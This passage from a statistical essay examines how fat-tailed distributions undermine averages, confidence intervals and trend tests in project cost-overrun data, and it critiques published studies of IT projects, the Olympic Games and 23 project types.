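The usual 95 percent confidence interval for a mean is the sample average plus or minus 1.96 times the sample standard deviation divided by √n. Under fat tails, if a sample contains no extreme outcomes, its average is too low and its standard deviation too small, so the interval is centered too low and is too narrow. In the example with α = 1.2, outcomes of 100 or less have a mean of 3.6 and a standard deviation of about 6.7. For a sample of 50, these figures give an interval from 1.8 to 5.5, which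 misses the true mean of 6.

Comparisons between groups have the same weakness. In the 2022 study, supply chain projects had an average cost ratio of 2.2, against 1.3 for enterprise resource planning, the software that companies use to run their accounts, orders and stock. One of the 684 supply chain projects had the highest ratio in the sample, about 280. Without it, the supply chain average would fall to 1.8 and the standard deviation from 13.0 to about 7.5. The median was 1.0 for supply chain projects and 0.9 for enterprise resource planning.

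Public projects had an average ratio of 2.1 and private ones 1.4. A t-test, the standard test for a difference between two means, would give a p-value of about 0.007, which most researchers would accept as strong evidence that the public sector does worse. But one more private project with a ratio of about 1,200 would raise the private average to 2.1. If private projects follow the curve for the whole sample, the chance that at least one of 1,748 has a ratio that high is about 4 percent.

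Flyvbjerg and colleagues warn that both t-tests and Wilcoxon tests are unreliable on such data. They are right about the t-test, but the warning seems too broad for the Wilcoxon test, which compares only the projects' ranks. If the highest cost ratio is 280, it has the same effect on the test as any other highest value would. The Wilcoxon test can show that projects in one group tend to have higher cost ratios, but it provides little information about which group loses more money in total.

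They also advise researchers to report medians and interquartile ranges (the span of the middle half of the data). Taleb objects to such robust statistics in general because a measure that barely changes after an extreme event may leave out the most important information. Both points are reasonable, because the median describes the typical project well but leaves out the cost of the extreme ones.

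The correlation coefficient divides by two standard deviations, so it is unstable whenever they are. Suppose the ten bridges from the first section have evenly spaced lengths and the most expensive one costs £645 million. The correlation between length and cost is about +0.5 if that bridge is the longest and about −0.5 if it is the shortest. The order of the other nine bridges makes little difference.

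More elaborate methods that rely on correlations have the same problem. Taleb simulated 30 unrelated variables and applied principal component analysis, which looks for common factors behind many variables. Because the variables were unrelated, all the components should have been equally important. With normal data, they became more equal as he raised the number of observations from 100 to 1,000, but with α = 1.5, some still falsely appeared much more important than others. An analyst looking for the causes of overruns in a few hundred projects could likewise find common factors that don't exist.

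### Simulations that add bounded ranges

Cost simulations get their spread from the stated ranges of the components, not from past totals. If the components are independent, high costs in some tend to offset low costs in others, and the total is close to normally distributed.

Suppose a project has ten components, each with a minimum cost of £8 million, a most likely cost of £10 million and a maximum of £20 million. If the costs follow independent triangular distributions, the total has a mean of £127 million and a standard deviation of £8.3 million. The P95 is about £140 million, and the total can never exceed £200 million. If each component's cost instead follows a Pareto distribution with the same mean and α = 1.5, there is a 3 percent chance that at least one component alone costs more than £200 million.

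The assumption of independence can be wrong even when every range is right. If each pair of components had a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the total would be £19.5 million instead of £8.3 million, even without fat tails.

An analyst can put fat-tailed inputs into the simulation, but the simulated average then converges slowly too. Increasing the number of runs from one to 10,000 divides the average's typical error by 100 when tails are thin, but only by about 5 when α = 1.2. More runs also cannot correct a wrong α.

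### When the ordinary tools work

Averages and standard deviations can still be useful. If α is above 2, the variance is finite, the ordinary central limit theorem applies, and the error of the average eventually shrinks at the usual rate, though how much data this takes is disputed.

Taleb argues that normal confidence intervals can be unreliable even when the variance is finite. He compares distributions using a number, κ (kappa), which is defined so that the mean absolute deviation of a total of n outcomes is n<sup>1/(2−κ)</sup> times that of a single outcome. For a normal distribution, κ is 0 and this factor is √n. At κ = 1 the factor is n, so averaging does not reduce the deviation. Taleb considers normal confidence intervals highly unreliable when κ exceeds 0.15. For 100 Pareto outcomes, κ is 0.28 at α = 3 and 0.21 at α = 4, although the variance is finite in both cases.

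He also calculates that a Pareto distribution with α = 3 needs 543 observations to match 30 from a normal distribution, and that a Student t distribution with the same exponent needs 120. The Student t is symmetrical and bell-shaped, with power-law tails. These numbers of observations look too high. His shortcut raises 30 to the power 1/(1 − κ), but his definition of κ implies a power of (2 − κ)/(2(1 − κ)). With that power and the κ values in his table, the Pareto distribution needs about 60 observations. His exact formula for the Student t gives about 44.

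The same calculation gives about 75 observations for a Pareto distribution with α = 2.5 and 120 with α = 2. Taleb and colleagues' rule of thumb is that anything with an exponent of 2.5 or less is impossible to forecast in practice. That therefore seems too strict for averages when the exponent is near 2.5. An agency with several hundred comparable projects and an exponent of 2.5 could make good use of their average.

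Estimating the standard deviation reliably requires thinner tails than estimating the average. At α = 3, the squares of the outcomes have an exponent of 1.5, so the sample variance settles as slowly as an average does at α = 1.5, and halving its error takes eight times as much data. The variance settles at the ordinary rate only if α is above 4. Between 2 and 4, planners can often trust the average but should be careful with the standard deviation.

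For a lognormal distribution, the number of projects needed to bring the standard deviation of the average down to 10 percent of the mean is 100(e<sup>σ²</sup> − 1). That is 28 projects at σ = 0.5, 172 at σ = 1 and about 5,400 at σ = 2. The variance is finite in all three cases, but few agencies have records of enough comparable projects to reach this precision at σ = 2.

### The max-to-sum check

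A planner can see how far a record depends on its largest project by calculating

R<sub>n</sub>(p) = largest x<sup>p</sup> / sum of all x<sup>p</sup>

for the first n projects and plotting the result as n grows. With p = 1, this is the largest outcome's share of the total, and it falls toward zero if the mean is finite. With p = 2, it is the largest outcome's share of the sum of squares, and it falls toward zero if the variance is finite. If the variance is infinite, the p = 2 line keeps jumping up as new extremes arrive. Taleb calls this an MS plot, for maximum to sum, and also draws it for p = 4, which shows whether the variance itself is stable enough to use.

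| | Largest share, p = 1 | Largest share, p = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten bridges, dearest £145m | 13% | 17% |
| Ten bridges, dearest £645m | 40% | 80% |
| 4,677 IT projects | 3% | 22% |

The largest project's share depends on the sample size, since with ten projects it must be at least 10 percent. The largest IT project makes up only 3 percent of the total, so the average does not depend heavily on any one project. But one project accounts for 22 percent of the sum of squares, while in a normally distributed sample of 4,677, the largest squared deviation from the mean would typically account for about 0.3 percent. A planner could use the IT average with caution but should not rely on the standard deviation.

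A high share means that the standard deviation from that sample is unreliable for budgeting, even though it does not prove that the variance is infinite. The plot also depends on the order of the projects, so shuffling them several times helps to show whether the pattern persists.

A low share is weaker evidence than a high one, because fat-tailed data can look thin-tailed until the first extreme outcome. Taleb's example is the Argentine stock market, where a single day, August 12, 2019, showed that the tail was much fatter than it had appeared from earlier data. An agency with no large overrun in 30 projects may have thin-tailed overruns, or it may not have had an extreme one yet.

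## What a record of past projects can and cannot show

When Gritsenko and colleagues call historical data a poor predictor, they could mean any of three things: that nobody can tell when the next extreme overrun will come, that the next one may be far larger than the worst so far, or that past projects do not reveal the distribution of overruns at all. The timing would be just as unpredictable if overruns were normally distributed, but the size of the next extreme depends heavily on the tail. With fat tails, it takes more projects to learn the distribution, but an accurate record can become useless only if the projects or their surroundings change.

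### A clean record

Suppose each of an organization's projects has a 5 percent chance of going badly wrong, independently of the others. The chance that none of the first 20 goes badly wrong is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36 percent. The chance of such a clean record falls below 5 percent only after 59 projects.

Twenty projects without one going badly wrong are still evidence against a high failure rate. If 14 percent of projects went badly wrong, only one organization in 20 would complete 20 projects without such a failure. At the rate of one in six that Flyvbjerg and Budzier reported for IT projects in 2011, fewer than 3 percent would. But such a record is weak evidence about rarer and larger overruns. Under the curve fitted in the 2022 IT study, each project has a 1.3 percent chance of costing more than ten times its estimate, so 77 percent of organizations with 20 projects would never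 have had an overrun that large.

These figures hold however fat the tail is, but they assume that projects fail independently. Projects that share a contractor or a technology may fail together, which makes clean records more common. In the extreme case, where either all 20 projects fail or none do, 95 percent of organizations would have a clean record.

### When the next extreme will come

If 21 independent projects come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to have the highest cost ratio, so the latest has a 1 in 21 chance of setting a record. Krug shows in *Records in a changing world* that this holds for any distribution. The expected number of records in n projects is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is close to ln n + 0.58. For the 4,677 IT projects, this gives about nine records, whether the tail is normal or follows a power law.

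The chance of a given wait for the next record is also the same for every distribution. After n projects, the chance that none of the next m breaks the record is n/(n + m). An agency with 20 projects has a 50 percent chance of a new record in its next 20, but a 9 percent chance of none in its next 200. The expected wait is the sum of n/(n + m) over all values of m, which is infinite.

In the 2022 study, Flyvbjerg and colleagues warn managers that nobody can predict when the next extreme overrun will happen, which they present as a lesson of the power law. The warning is right, but it follows from overruns being independent and would apply equally if they were normally distributed. Schumann, Moloney and Davidsen (2011), in *Extreme value and record statistics in heavy-tailed processes with long-range memory*, simulated fat-tailed series in which large values tend to follow large values. Extremes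 cluster in such series, so a forecaster can use the size of the last one to update the risk of the next. Project overruns might cluster if, for example, a jump in steel prices hit many projects at once.

The rate of bad outcomes is much easier to predict than their dates. If 5 percent of independent projects go badly wrong, about ten in a group of 200 will, give or take three.

### How large it may be

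Among n outcomes from a Pareto distribution with minimum m, the expected number above x is n(m/x)<sup>α</sup>. The largest outcome should lie roughly where this number equals one, which is at

x = m × n<sup>1/α</sup>

The largest outcome therefore grows roughly as n<sup>1/α</sup>. For IT projects, where α is 1.3, Flyvbjerg and colleagues give the rate as n<sup>0.77</sup>. Doubling the number of projects then multiplies the largest ratio by about 1.7, which is much slower than the exponential growth they describe. The rule fits their sample well. With 495 projects above a ratio of 2.0, it puts the largest ratio at about 240, and the two largest were about 240 and 280.

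According to *Pareto models for risk management* (2019), the average of all outcomes above a threshold in a Pareto distribution is α/(α − 1) times the threshold, however high the threshold is. A new record is therefore on average three times the old one at α = 1.5 and one and a half times the old one at α = 3.

| Distribution | Growth of the largest outcome with ten times as many projects | Average new record, relative to the old |
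|---|---|---|
| Normal* | 1.3 times | 1.09 times |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 2.2 times | 1.5 times |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 4.6 times | 3 times |
| Pareto, α = 1.3 | 5.9 times | 4.3 times |
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | 8.1 times | 11 times |

*Distances above the mean, for a rise from 100 to 1,000 projects and for an old record three standard deviations above the mean.

A few enormous jumps pull these averages up. The median new record is only 2<sup>1/α</sup> times the old one, or about 1.6 times at α = 1.5. If the IT curve holds beyond the data, the ratio of the first project to exceed 280 would have a median of about 480 and an average of about 1,200.

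Under a normal distribution, a new record usually exceeds the old one only slightly. Suppose bridge costs have a mean of £110 million and a standard deviation of £15 million, and the most expensive bridge so far cost £155 million. The next bridge to break that record would cost about £159 million on average. A planner who budgeted 50 percent more than the old record would almost certainly have enough to cover the new one. If costs instead had a power-law tail with α = 1.5, the same margin would fail to cover 54 percent of new records.

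A new record can be much larger than the old one even when the variance is finite. For a lognormal distribution with a median of 1 and σ = 2, the value that breaks a record of 100 averages about 264, or 2.6 times the old record. This ratio falls as the record rises, to about 2.0 for a record of 1,000, while for a power law it stays the same.

### Regression to the mean and regression to the tail

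In 1886 Francis Galton, an English scientist who studied heredity, compared the heights of parents and their children. *Galton's Family Heights Data Revisited* (2015) quotes his finding that the children of tall parents tended to be shorter than their parents, and the children of short parents taller. The children deviated from the average by about two-thirds as much as their parents did. Galton called this regression towards mediocrity, and statisticians now call it regression to the mean.

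Regression to the mean happens whenever two quantities are imperfectly correlated. In an example from *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), a woman two standard deviations above average in height is predicted to be only 0.82 standard deviations above average in weight, and the same is true with height and weight swapped. This happens without any force pulling people toward the average. The same pattern can mislead an agency that introduces new controls after a disastrous project, because the next project will probably go better even if the controls are useless.

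In the Olympics paper, Flyvbjerg and colleagues contrast regression to the mean with "regression to the tail", the idea that a new extreme will in time exceed the largest so far. They describe regression to the mean as the tendency of sample averages to approach the true average, but that is the law of large numbers. Fat tails affect the two differently. They slow or prevent the convergence of sample averages, yet an ordinary project is still likely to follow an extreme one. In the IT sample, 89 percent of projects had a cost ratio of 2.0 or less, so if projects are independent, the project after the one with a ratio of 280 has roughly an 89 percent chance of a ratio that low. Flyvbjerg and colleagues therefore go too far when they call regression to the mean meaningless for such distributions.

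Flyvbjerg has also given different conditions for regression to the tail. The Olympics paper applies it to any distribution with "non-vanishing probability density towards infinity", which presumably means any value, however large, is possible. A footnote in the 2022 IT study repeats this condition but limits the idea to distributions with infinite variance. Flyvbjerg's 2020 essay for Salon also gives the broad condition, but defines the "law" as extremes so large and frequent that the mean does not converge. That requires a tail exponent of 1 or less, which would exclude the Olympic Games, whose fitted exponents are between 1.2 and 1.7.

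Under its broadest definition, the law is true but does not distinguish fat tails from thin ones, because normal samples break records just as often. Flyvbjerg and colleagues write that the frequency of new extremes and the margin by which they exceed earlier records both indicate how fat a tail is. If a new extreme means a new record, only the margin does. Limiting the law to infinite variance does not help, because the lognormal distribution has finite variance and also produces large jumps. The factor α/(α − 1) is more useful to a planner than the law because it measures how bad the next record is likely to be.

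Even if a record overrun is certain to be broken eventually, that may take a very long time. Montreal's 720 percent cost overrun in 1976 is still the largest among the 23 Olympic Games up to 2024 whose overruns are known. If nothing about the Games changes, there is an even chance that none of the next 23, which would take 46 years, will exceed it.

### Whether past projects reveal the distribution

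Taleb (2020) notes in a commentary on pandemic forecasts that the chance of exceeding a given threshold is fairly easy to estimate, even when the mean and variance are unstable. If 5 percent of 400 independent projects cost more than twice their estimates, the standard error of that percentage is about 1.1 percentage points, however fat the tail is. Taleb considers such probabilities of little use for managing risk because they don't show how far outcomes go beyond the threshold.

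A planner therefore needs the tail exponent as well. If k projects lie in the tail and the point where it begins is known, the standard error of the estimated exponent is about α/√k. With 25 such projects and an estimate of 1.5, it is 0.3. An exponent one standard error above the estimate, 1.8, implies that a new record value averages 2.25 times the old one, while an exponent one standard error below, 1.2, implies six times. Past projects do provide information about the tail, but 25 of them leave a wide range of possibilities.

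*Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails* (2019) argues that planners who ignore possible errors in their error estimates underestimate the chance of extreme outcomes, and that they should treat the future as more fat-tailed than the past. Suppose bridge costs are normally distributed, but the standard deviation is equally likely to be £10 million or £20 million. The chance of a bridge costing at least £45 million more than the mean is then 0.6 percent. A planner who used the average, £15 million, would put it at 0.13 percent.

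All of this assumes that future projects resemble past ones. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no significant trend in the size of overruns in their IT data over 13 years (p = 0.737). That is some evidence of stability, but their projects ended between 2002 and 2014, so it does not cover later projects.

Counting record-breaking values is another way to look for change. It needs no assumption about the distribution, but it isn't very sensitive. Krug calculated how many records to expect when a power-law distribution steadily widens. With a tail exponent of 1.5 and a width that grows as the square root of the number of projects, the expected number rises by about 75 percent. Over 100 projects, the distribution would become ten times as wide, but there would be only about eight records instead of five. Since the count normally varies by about two either way, an analyst could easily miss the change.

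Wars pose the same difficulty. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) examines whether the "long peace", the absence of very large wars since 1945, reflects a real change. The data from 1823 to 2003 are consistent with an unchanged process, despite enormous changes in population, technology and the number of states. The peace would have to last nearly 100 more years to distinguish a real change from good luck.

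### The Olympic trend

The Olympic Games are a hard case because there are so few of them. In the 2020 paper, Flyvbjerg and colleagues wrote that fat tails prevented them from reliably establishing time trends. In *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024*, Budzier and Flyvbjerg reported that overruns had fallen until 2008 and risen since. They fitted two straight lines with a break between them, and both slopes were statistically significant (p < 0.02).

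The 2020 paper's warning is sound for the usual method, but the paper was too pessimistic in ruling out trends of every kind. Taleb argues that ordinary least-squares regression, which fits a line by minimizing squared errors, does not work when the variance is infinite, and that the fit will look better than it is. But the 2024 analysis used a logarithmic scale. If cost ratios follow a power law, their logarithms have a much thinner, exponential tail with a finite variance. A line fitted to the logarithms can therefore show a trend in typical overruns, though not in the average overrun.

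| Games | With known overruns | Median overrun | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1988 | 5 of 16 | 181% | 65% to 720% |
| 1992–2008 | 10 of 10 | 85% | 2% to 277% |
| 2010–2024 | 8 of 8 | 122% | 2% to 352% |

Kendall's rank test is a useful check because it uses only the order of the overruns, so extreme values cannot distort it. On the published figures, it supports the fall up to 2008, with a p-value of about 0.004. Most of the early Games have no usable data, but the p-value is still about 0.02 for 1992 to 2008 alone. The evidence for a rise is much weaker, with a p-value of about 0.7 for the eight Games from 2010 on. Including Beijing 2008 lowers it to about 0.3, but Beijing's overrun of 2 percent ties for the lowest on record, so almost any series that starts there will appear to rise.

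Even the p-values for the fall are somewhat too low, because Budzier and Flyvbjerg chose 2008 as the turning point after seeing the data. The figures for Rio 2016 and Paris 2024 are also provisional, because Rio had not published final accounts and the 115 percent overrun for Paris was estimated before the Games. If the Paris overrun had reached 160 percent, the p-value for a rise since 2010 would still be about 0.4.

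Budzier and Flyvbjerg conclude that the International Olympic Committee's program for passing knowledge between hosts failed to reduce overruns. The trend in overruns cannot establish this, because nobody knows how large later overruns would have been without the program. The overrun had already dropped to 56 percent at Nagano in 1998, before the program began informally with Sydney 2000.

The 23 Games give much firmer evidence that overruns are normal, since all of them went over budget. If even 12 percent of Games could be expected to finish on or under budget, the chance of 23 overruns in a row would be only about 5 percent.

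### What is missing from the record

Sometimes the original budget is lost or replaced. For 11 of the 34 Olympic Games from 1960 to 2024, researchers could not find reliable figures for both estimated and final cost. London won the 2012 Games with an estimate that the organizers roughly doubled two years later. They announced that the Games were under budget because the final cost was slightly below the new budget, but it was 76 percent above the bid estimate after adjusting for inflation.

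Companies also choose whether to share their data. Flyvbjerg and colleagues contacted 367 firms for the IT study, and 29 agreed to take part. The researchers suspect that firms willing to share perform better than the rest, which would make the true overruns worse than those in the sample. This is plausible, but about half the sample came from US government agencies through freedom of information requests, where willingness to share mattered less. The tails of the government and company samples did not differ significantly (p = 0.648), which makes a large bias from volunteering less likely, though government projects may differ from private ones in other ways.

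The IT study also leaves out terminated projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that including them would only make the results worse. That is probably true of the money lost, but not necessarily of the cost ratio. A project abandoned after spending 40 percent of its budget has a cost ratio of 0.4, even though the owner got nothing for the money.

The more serious problem for estimating the tail is that owners may cancel a project because its expected cost has risen too far. In 2023 the Australian state of Victoria canceled the 2026 Commonwealth Games after the expected cost reportedly rose from A$2.6 billion to between A$6 billion and A$7 billion. At that price, the cost ratio would have been between 2.3 and 2.7. Denver gave up the 1976 Winter Olympics after voters rejected the Games, partly because they were worried about cost overruns. A list of completed projects would include neither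 event.

Cancellations like these make a clean record even less reassuring. Suppose again that 5 percent of projects go badly wrong, but owners cancel half of those before completion. Only about 2.6 percent of completed projects would then be disasters, and the chance of finding none among 20 completed projects would rise from 36 percent to about 59 percent.

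## Measured cost overruns across types of project

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and their colleagues have produced most of the published estimates of how fat the tails of project costs are. Their work covers IT projects, the Olympic Games and, since 2025, a comparison of 23 types of project. Other teams have studied software, roads, railways and power plants, but they usually report averages, which give little information about tails.

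### IT projects

In Flyvbjerg and Budzier's 2011 study of IT projects, one in six projects overran its budget by 200 percent on average and its schedule by almost 70 percent.

In *Overspend?*, Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that 18 percent of public-sector projects had cost overruns of more than 25 percent. The share was 41 percent for data management systems, 24 percent for standard software, and 21 percent for online government services. They also found that each additional year of duration raised the average overrun by 4.2 percentage points.

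The 2022 study is much larger, with 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014. About half of them, 2,739, came from the 29 firms that agreed to share their records. Some of these firms were software suppliers or consultancies that ran projects for clients, so the projects belong to 872 companies. The researchers accepted data only from firms that formally tracked both estimates and results. The other 2,653 projects came from 104 US federal agencies, which must submit cost estimates for their IT projects and report what they spend each year.

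Cost ratios are available for 4,677 of the projects. The estimates came from the final business case and typically included a contingency of no more than 15 percent. Neither the estimates nor the final costs covered maintenance or operation.

The median cost ratio was 1.0, and the mean was 1.8. Flyvbjerg and colleagues later clarified that 1,870 projects, or 40 percent, went over budget, and that 495, or 11 percent, cost more than twice their estimates. The original paper's figure of 26.5 percent for cost ratios above 2.0 is a share of the over-budget projects. Reading it as a share of all projects would overstate the chance that costs more than double by a factor of 2.5.

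Most of these projects were small. The median estimate was $0.7 million, and a project budgeted at $1,500 had the highest cost ratio. A mean cost ratio gives that project the same weight as one budgeted at $100 million, so it does not measure the group's total loss. But small projects do not seem to explain the fat tail, because Flyvbjerg and colleagues found similar tails when they split the sample into three groups by estimated cost.

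Spending is even more concentrated than the overrun ratios. The projects with a usable final cost totaled $56.5 billion in 2015 prices, and one private project accounted for $8.7 billion of that. Without it, the average cost of a private project would fall from $12.5 million to about $5 million. No recorded estimate in its category exceeded $203 million, so unless its estimate is missing, the project cost more than 40 times its estimate.

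Comparisons between groups in this sample call for caution. The researchers found no significant difference in overruns between short, medium and long projects (p = 0.933), which does not fit the earlier finding that each year adds 4.2 points. That earlier figure is an average, so a few extreme projects could have produced it. The paper's counts by project type are also inconsistent. In its text, supply chain projects are the largest group, at 25 percent of the sample, but its table of cost ratios lists 684 of them and 1,612 enterprise resource planning projects.

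### Cost, effort and schedule

For some of the projects, the researchers also had planned and actual values for effort (labor) or duration. They fitted power laws to the ratios between planned and actual values here too. The table lists tail exponents, converted from the paper's density exponents.

| | Projects | Fitted tail starts at a ratio of | Tail exponent | Mean ratio in the fitted tail | Variance |
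|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 4,677 | 2.00 | 1.3 | 8.7 | infinite |
| Effort | 158 | 1.49 | 1.6 | 4.0 | infinite |
| Schedule | 962 | 1.08 | 2.3 | 1.9 | finite |

On these figures, delays are much less extreme than cost overruns. Only 0.5 percent of projects in the schedule tail would exceed ten times the ratio at which the tail starts, compared with 5 percent in the cost tail. The average delay is therefore a usable forecast, but with a tail exponent of 2.3, the standard deviation stabilizes slowly as more projects are added.

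The three exponents are not fully comparable, because the fitted tails start at different ratios. The schedule tail includes every project that finished more than 8 percent late, so ordinary delays strongly influence its exponent. When the researchers fitted the cost data from a ratio of 1.0 upward, they got an exponent of 2.2, almost the same as for schedule. The exponent for effort is also uncertain because the sample is small. If 40 of the 158 projects were in the tail, the exponent's standard error would be about 0.25, and a finite variance would be quite possible.

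Flyvbjerg and colleagues review a study by Little of 106 software projects at one company. On average, the projects took twice as long as planned, and the worst overran its schedule by almost 700 percent. Little concluded that the ratios of actual to planned duration followed a lognormal distribution, which also has a finite variance.

### The Olympic Games

The Olympic figures cover only the costs of staging the sports events. They leave out roads, railways, airports and hotels, which often cost more than the Games themselves. Each overrun is the final cost compared with the estimate in the city's bid, with inflation removed from both. The bid is a reasonable starting point because the host must guarantee to cover any overrun.

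Flyvbjerg and colleagues found usable cost figures for 19 of the 30 Olympic Games from 1960 to 2016. The average cost overrun was 172 percent and the median 118 percent. Fifteen of the 19 Games overran by more than 50 percent, and ten by more than 100 percent. The average was 213 percent for the Summer Games and 142 percent for the Winter Games, but without Montreal 1976 the Summer average would be 141 percent.

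Three power laws were fitted to the cost ratios of the Olympic Games. The tail exponent was 1.2 for a simple Pareto distribution covering all 19 Games, about 1.6 for a more flexible version with three parameters, and 1.7 for a curve that starts at a ratio of about 1.5. A lognormal distribution also fitted the data.

The paper's best estimates give all three curves a finite mean, as its body text notes, but its abstract attributes an "infinite mean and variance" to Olympic costs, and Budzier and Flyvbjerg repeat the claim about the mean in their 2024 update. The data do not rule out an infinite mean, because with only 19 Games the standard error of the lowest exponent is almost 0.3.

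Flyvbjerg and colleagues also estimated the true mean from the fitted curves and concluded that hosts should expect an average overrun of 172 to 746 percent. The top of this range looks too high. It corresponds to a mean ratio of actual to estimated cost of 8.46, apparently from the curve with an exponent of 1.2, but the standard formula gives 6.1 for that curve. Another of their estimates, a ratio of 3.59, matches the curve that covers only Games with ratios above 1.5. Including the four Games below 1.5 lowers the mean to about 3.1, an overrun of about 210 percent.

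The 2024 update added PyeongChang, Tokyo, Beijing 2022 and Paris, with overruns of 2, 128, 149 and 115 percent. The average over 23 Games fell to 159 percent, while the median stayed at 118 percent. Without Montreal, the average would be 134 percent.

The results also depend on how researchers treat inflation and what they count as a cost. The overrun for Sarajevo 1984 was 1,257 percent with inflation included and 118 percent after Budzier and Flyvbjerg removed it. Tokyo's official accounts show a cost of $13.7 billion, but they exclude land and the city's own spending, which would raise the total to at least $19.2 billion.

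### Twenty-three types of project

The broadest comparison comes from the Oxford researchers' database of more than 16,000 projects. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) covers the 11,011 projects, in 126 countries, whose costs could be compared on the same basis. The data came from the owners' accounts and from written sources such as audits, official reports and academic research. The researchers excluded interviews, questionnaires and newspaper articles. They measured every overrun from the final investment decision, adjusted for inflation, and included only project types with at least ten projects.

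The table shows 12 of the 23 types. The last column comes from the 2024 Olympic paper, which used a slightly different version of the database.

| Type | Projects | Mean cost ratio | Share above 1.5 | Share on or under budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1.01 | 2.4% | 61% |
| Wind power | 84 | 1.12 | 7.1% | 45% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 1.15 | 10.0% | 42% |
| Mining | 886 | 1.27 | 16.9% | 51% |
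| Oil and gas | 116 | 1.31 | 19.8% | 19% |
| Rail | 372 | 1.39 | 27.2% | 29% |
| Buildings | 186 | 1.58 | 28.5% | 29% |
| IT | 5,360 | 1.73 | 18.3% | 59% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 1.75 | 37.3% | 26%* |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 2.20 | 54.6% | 3% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 2.57 | 76.2% | 0% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 3.33 | 52.0% | 9% |

*All dams.

A road has a 10 percent chance of costing more than one and a half times its estimate, while a nuclear power plant has a more than 50 percent chance. An agency that applied one average overrun to every kind of project would set aside far too much for roads and far too little for nuclear plants.

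Some of the shares are based on very few projects. Only one of 41 solar projects had a ratio above 1.5, and a 95 percent confidence interval for the true share extends to about 13 percent, so solar may not be safer than roads in this respect. For nuclear waste storage, 13 of 25 projects exceeded 1.5, so the share has a standard error of 10 percentage points. Flyvbjerg and colleagues write that the largest average overrun, 233 percent, is 233 times the smallest, 1 percent. If the solar average had been 3 percent, the multiple would have been 78. The average cost ratio for nuclear storage is 3.3 times that for solar.

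The averages also shift as the database changes. The 2024 version had 540 rail projects with an average overrun of 34 percent, while the 2026 version has 372 with an average of 39 percent. Over a longer period, the IT average has moved much more than the others. The Oxford researchers reported 27 percent for the 1,471 projects and 107 percent for a group of major IT investments, both published in 2011, then 80 percent in 2022 and 73 percent in 2026. For roads, they reported 20 percent in 2002 and 15 percent in 2026. Fat tails would make the IT average unstable in this way, but the mix of projects also differed between studies.

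### How IT can look ordinary and still have the worst tail

The average IT overrun is 73 percent, more than twice the oil and gas average, although IT is not an especially risky type by most of the measures in the table. Among the types shown, only solar power has a larger share of projects on or under budget, and a smaller share of projects is above 1.5 in IT than in oil and gas, rail or buildings.

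The explanation is the size of the worst IT overruns. Percival, in a newsletter on changes in government services, reports from the researchers' 2025 paper on IT that projects with overruns above 50 percent averaged 453 percent over budget. These made up 18.3 percent of projects, and the average overrun across all projects was 73 percent. The remaining 82 percent must therefore have finished about 12 percent under budget on average, so the overall average is not typical of either group.

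For oil and gas, the same arithmetic gives a much smaller figure. If the 80 percent of projects with a ratio of 1.5 or less finished on budget on average, the others overran by an average of about 156 percent. Only 19 percent of oil and gas projects stayed within budget, so the first group probably ran somewhat over on average, which would make the figure for the others lower still.

The tail exponent shows how extreme the worst overruns get, which the median and the share of projects above 1.5 do not. One type of project can therefore have a higher median and a larger share above 1.5 than another, but a thinner tail.

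Suppose 18 percent of type A projects have a cost ratio above 1.5 and the tail beyond that point has an exponent of 1.3. For type B, the share is 55 percent and the exponent is 2.5.

| Cost ratio above | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 18% | 55% |
| 3 | 7.3% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 30 | 0.4% | 0.03% |

Type B projects are more likely than type A projects to exceed a given ratio of actual to estimated cost until that ratio reaches about 3.8, after which the order reverses. A planner who compared P80s would choose type A, because its P80 is below 1.5 and type B's is about 2.25. But a type A project is about 12 times as likely as a type B project to cost more than 30 times its estimate.

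### Tail exponents by type

In *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025), Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues fitted a Pareto distribution to the upper tail of each of the 23 types. They found that only IT had a tail exponent of 1 or less, which implies an infinite mean as well as an infinite variance. Percival gives the IT exponent as 0.92.

The exponent of 0.92 is lower than the 1.3 in the 2022 study, although the two samples probably share most of their projects. It fits the less extreme overruns poorly. If a power law with this exponent began at a ratio of 1.0, 69 percent of the over-budget IT projects would have ratios above 1.5. The actual share is about 45 percent, since 41 percent of IT projects went over budget and 18.3 percent exceeded 1.5. An exponent below 1 might still describe the far tail, where the 2022 study also found such values.

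The comparison with other types is also limited because the number of projects in the tail varies widely. About 980 IT projects had a ratio above 1.5, compared with 107 nuclear power plants, 16 Olympic Games and 13 nuclear waste stores. For a type with 13 projects in the tail and an estimated exponent of 1.3, the standard error would be about 0.36, so the true exponent could easily be below 1. A larger sample is also more likely to contain an extreme project. At an exponent of 1.3, the highest ratio among 980 tail projects would typically be about 28 times the highest among 13. The ranking of IT as the worst type is therefore less certain than the finding that its tail is fat.

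The 2026 paper gives tail exponents for two broad groups rather than for each of the 23 project types. The exponent is 2.63 for solar, wind, electricity transmission and pipelines combined, and 0.97 for the other 19 types combined. Flyvbjerg and colleagues interpret an exponent of 0.97 as infinite and unpredictable risk.

The second figure is a poor guide to roads, railways or dams. IT accounts for 5,360 of the 10,399 projects in that group, and in a mixture of power laws, the one with the smallest exponent dominates the far tail. The pooled exponent could therefore be below 1 because of IT alone. The 2025 paper fitted the other 18 types separately and found an exponent above 1 for each. A road agency that used 0.97 would be assuming a fatter tail than the paper found for road projects.

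### Other measurements of IT projects

Earlier studies of software and IT by other teams are much smaller. Flyvbjerg and colleagues list several in their 2022 paper. Jenkins and colleagues interviewed managers about 72 systems in 23 organizations, and the largest cost overrun was 525 percent. Langer and colleagues found that costs were skewed across 530 projects by an Indian software vendor. *Project failure en masse* describes four projects in one business unit, which overran by 4, 12, 223 and 320 percent.

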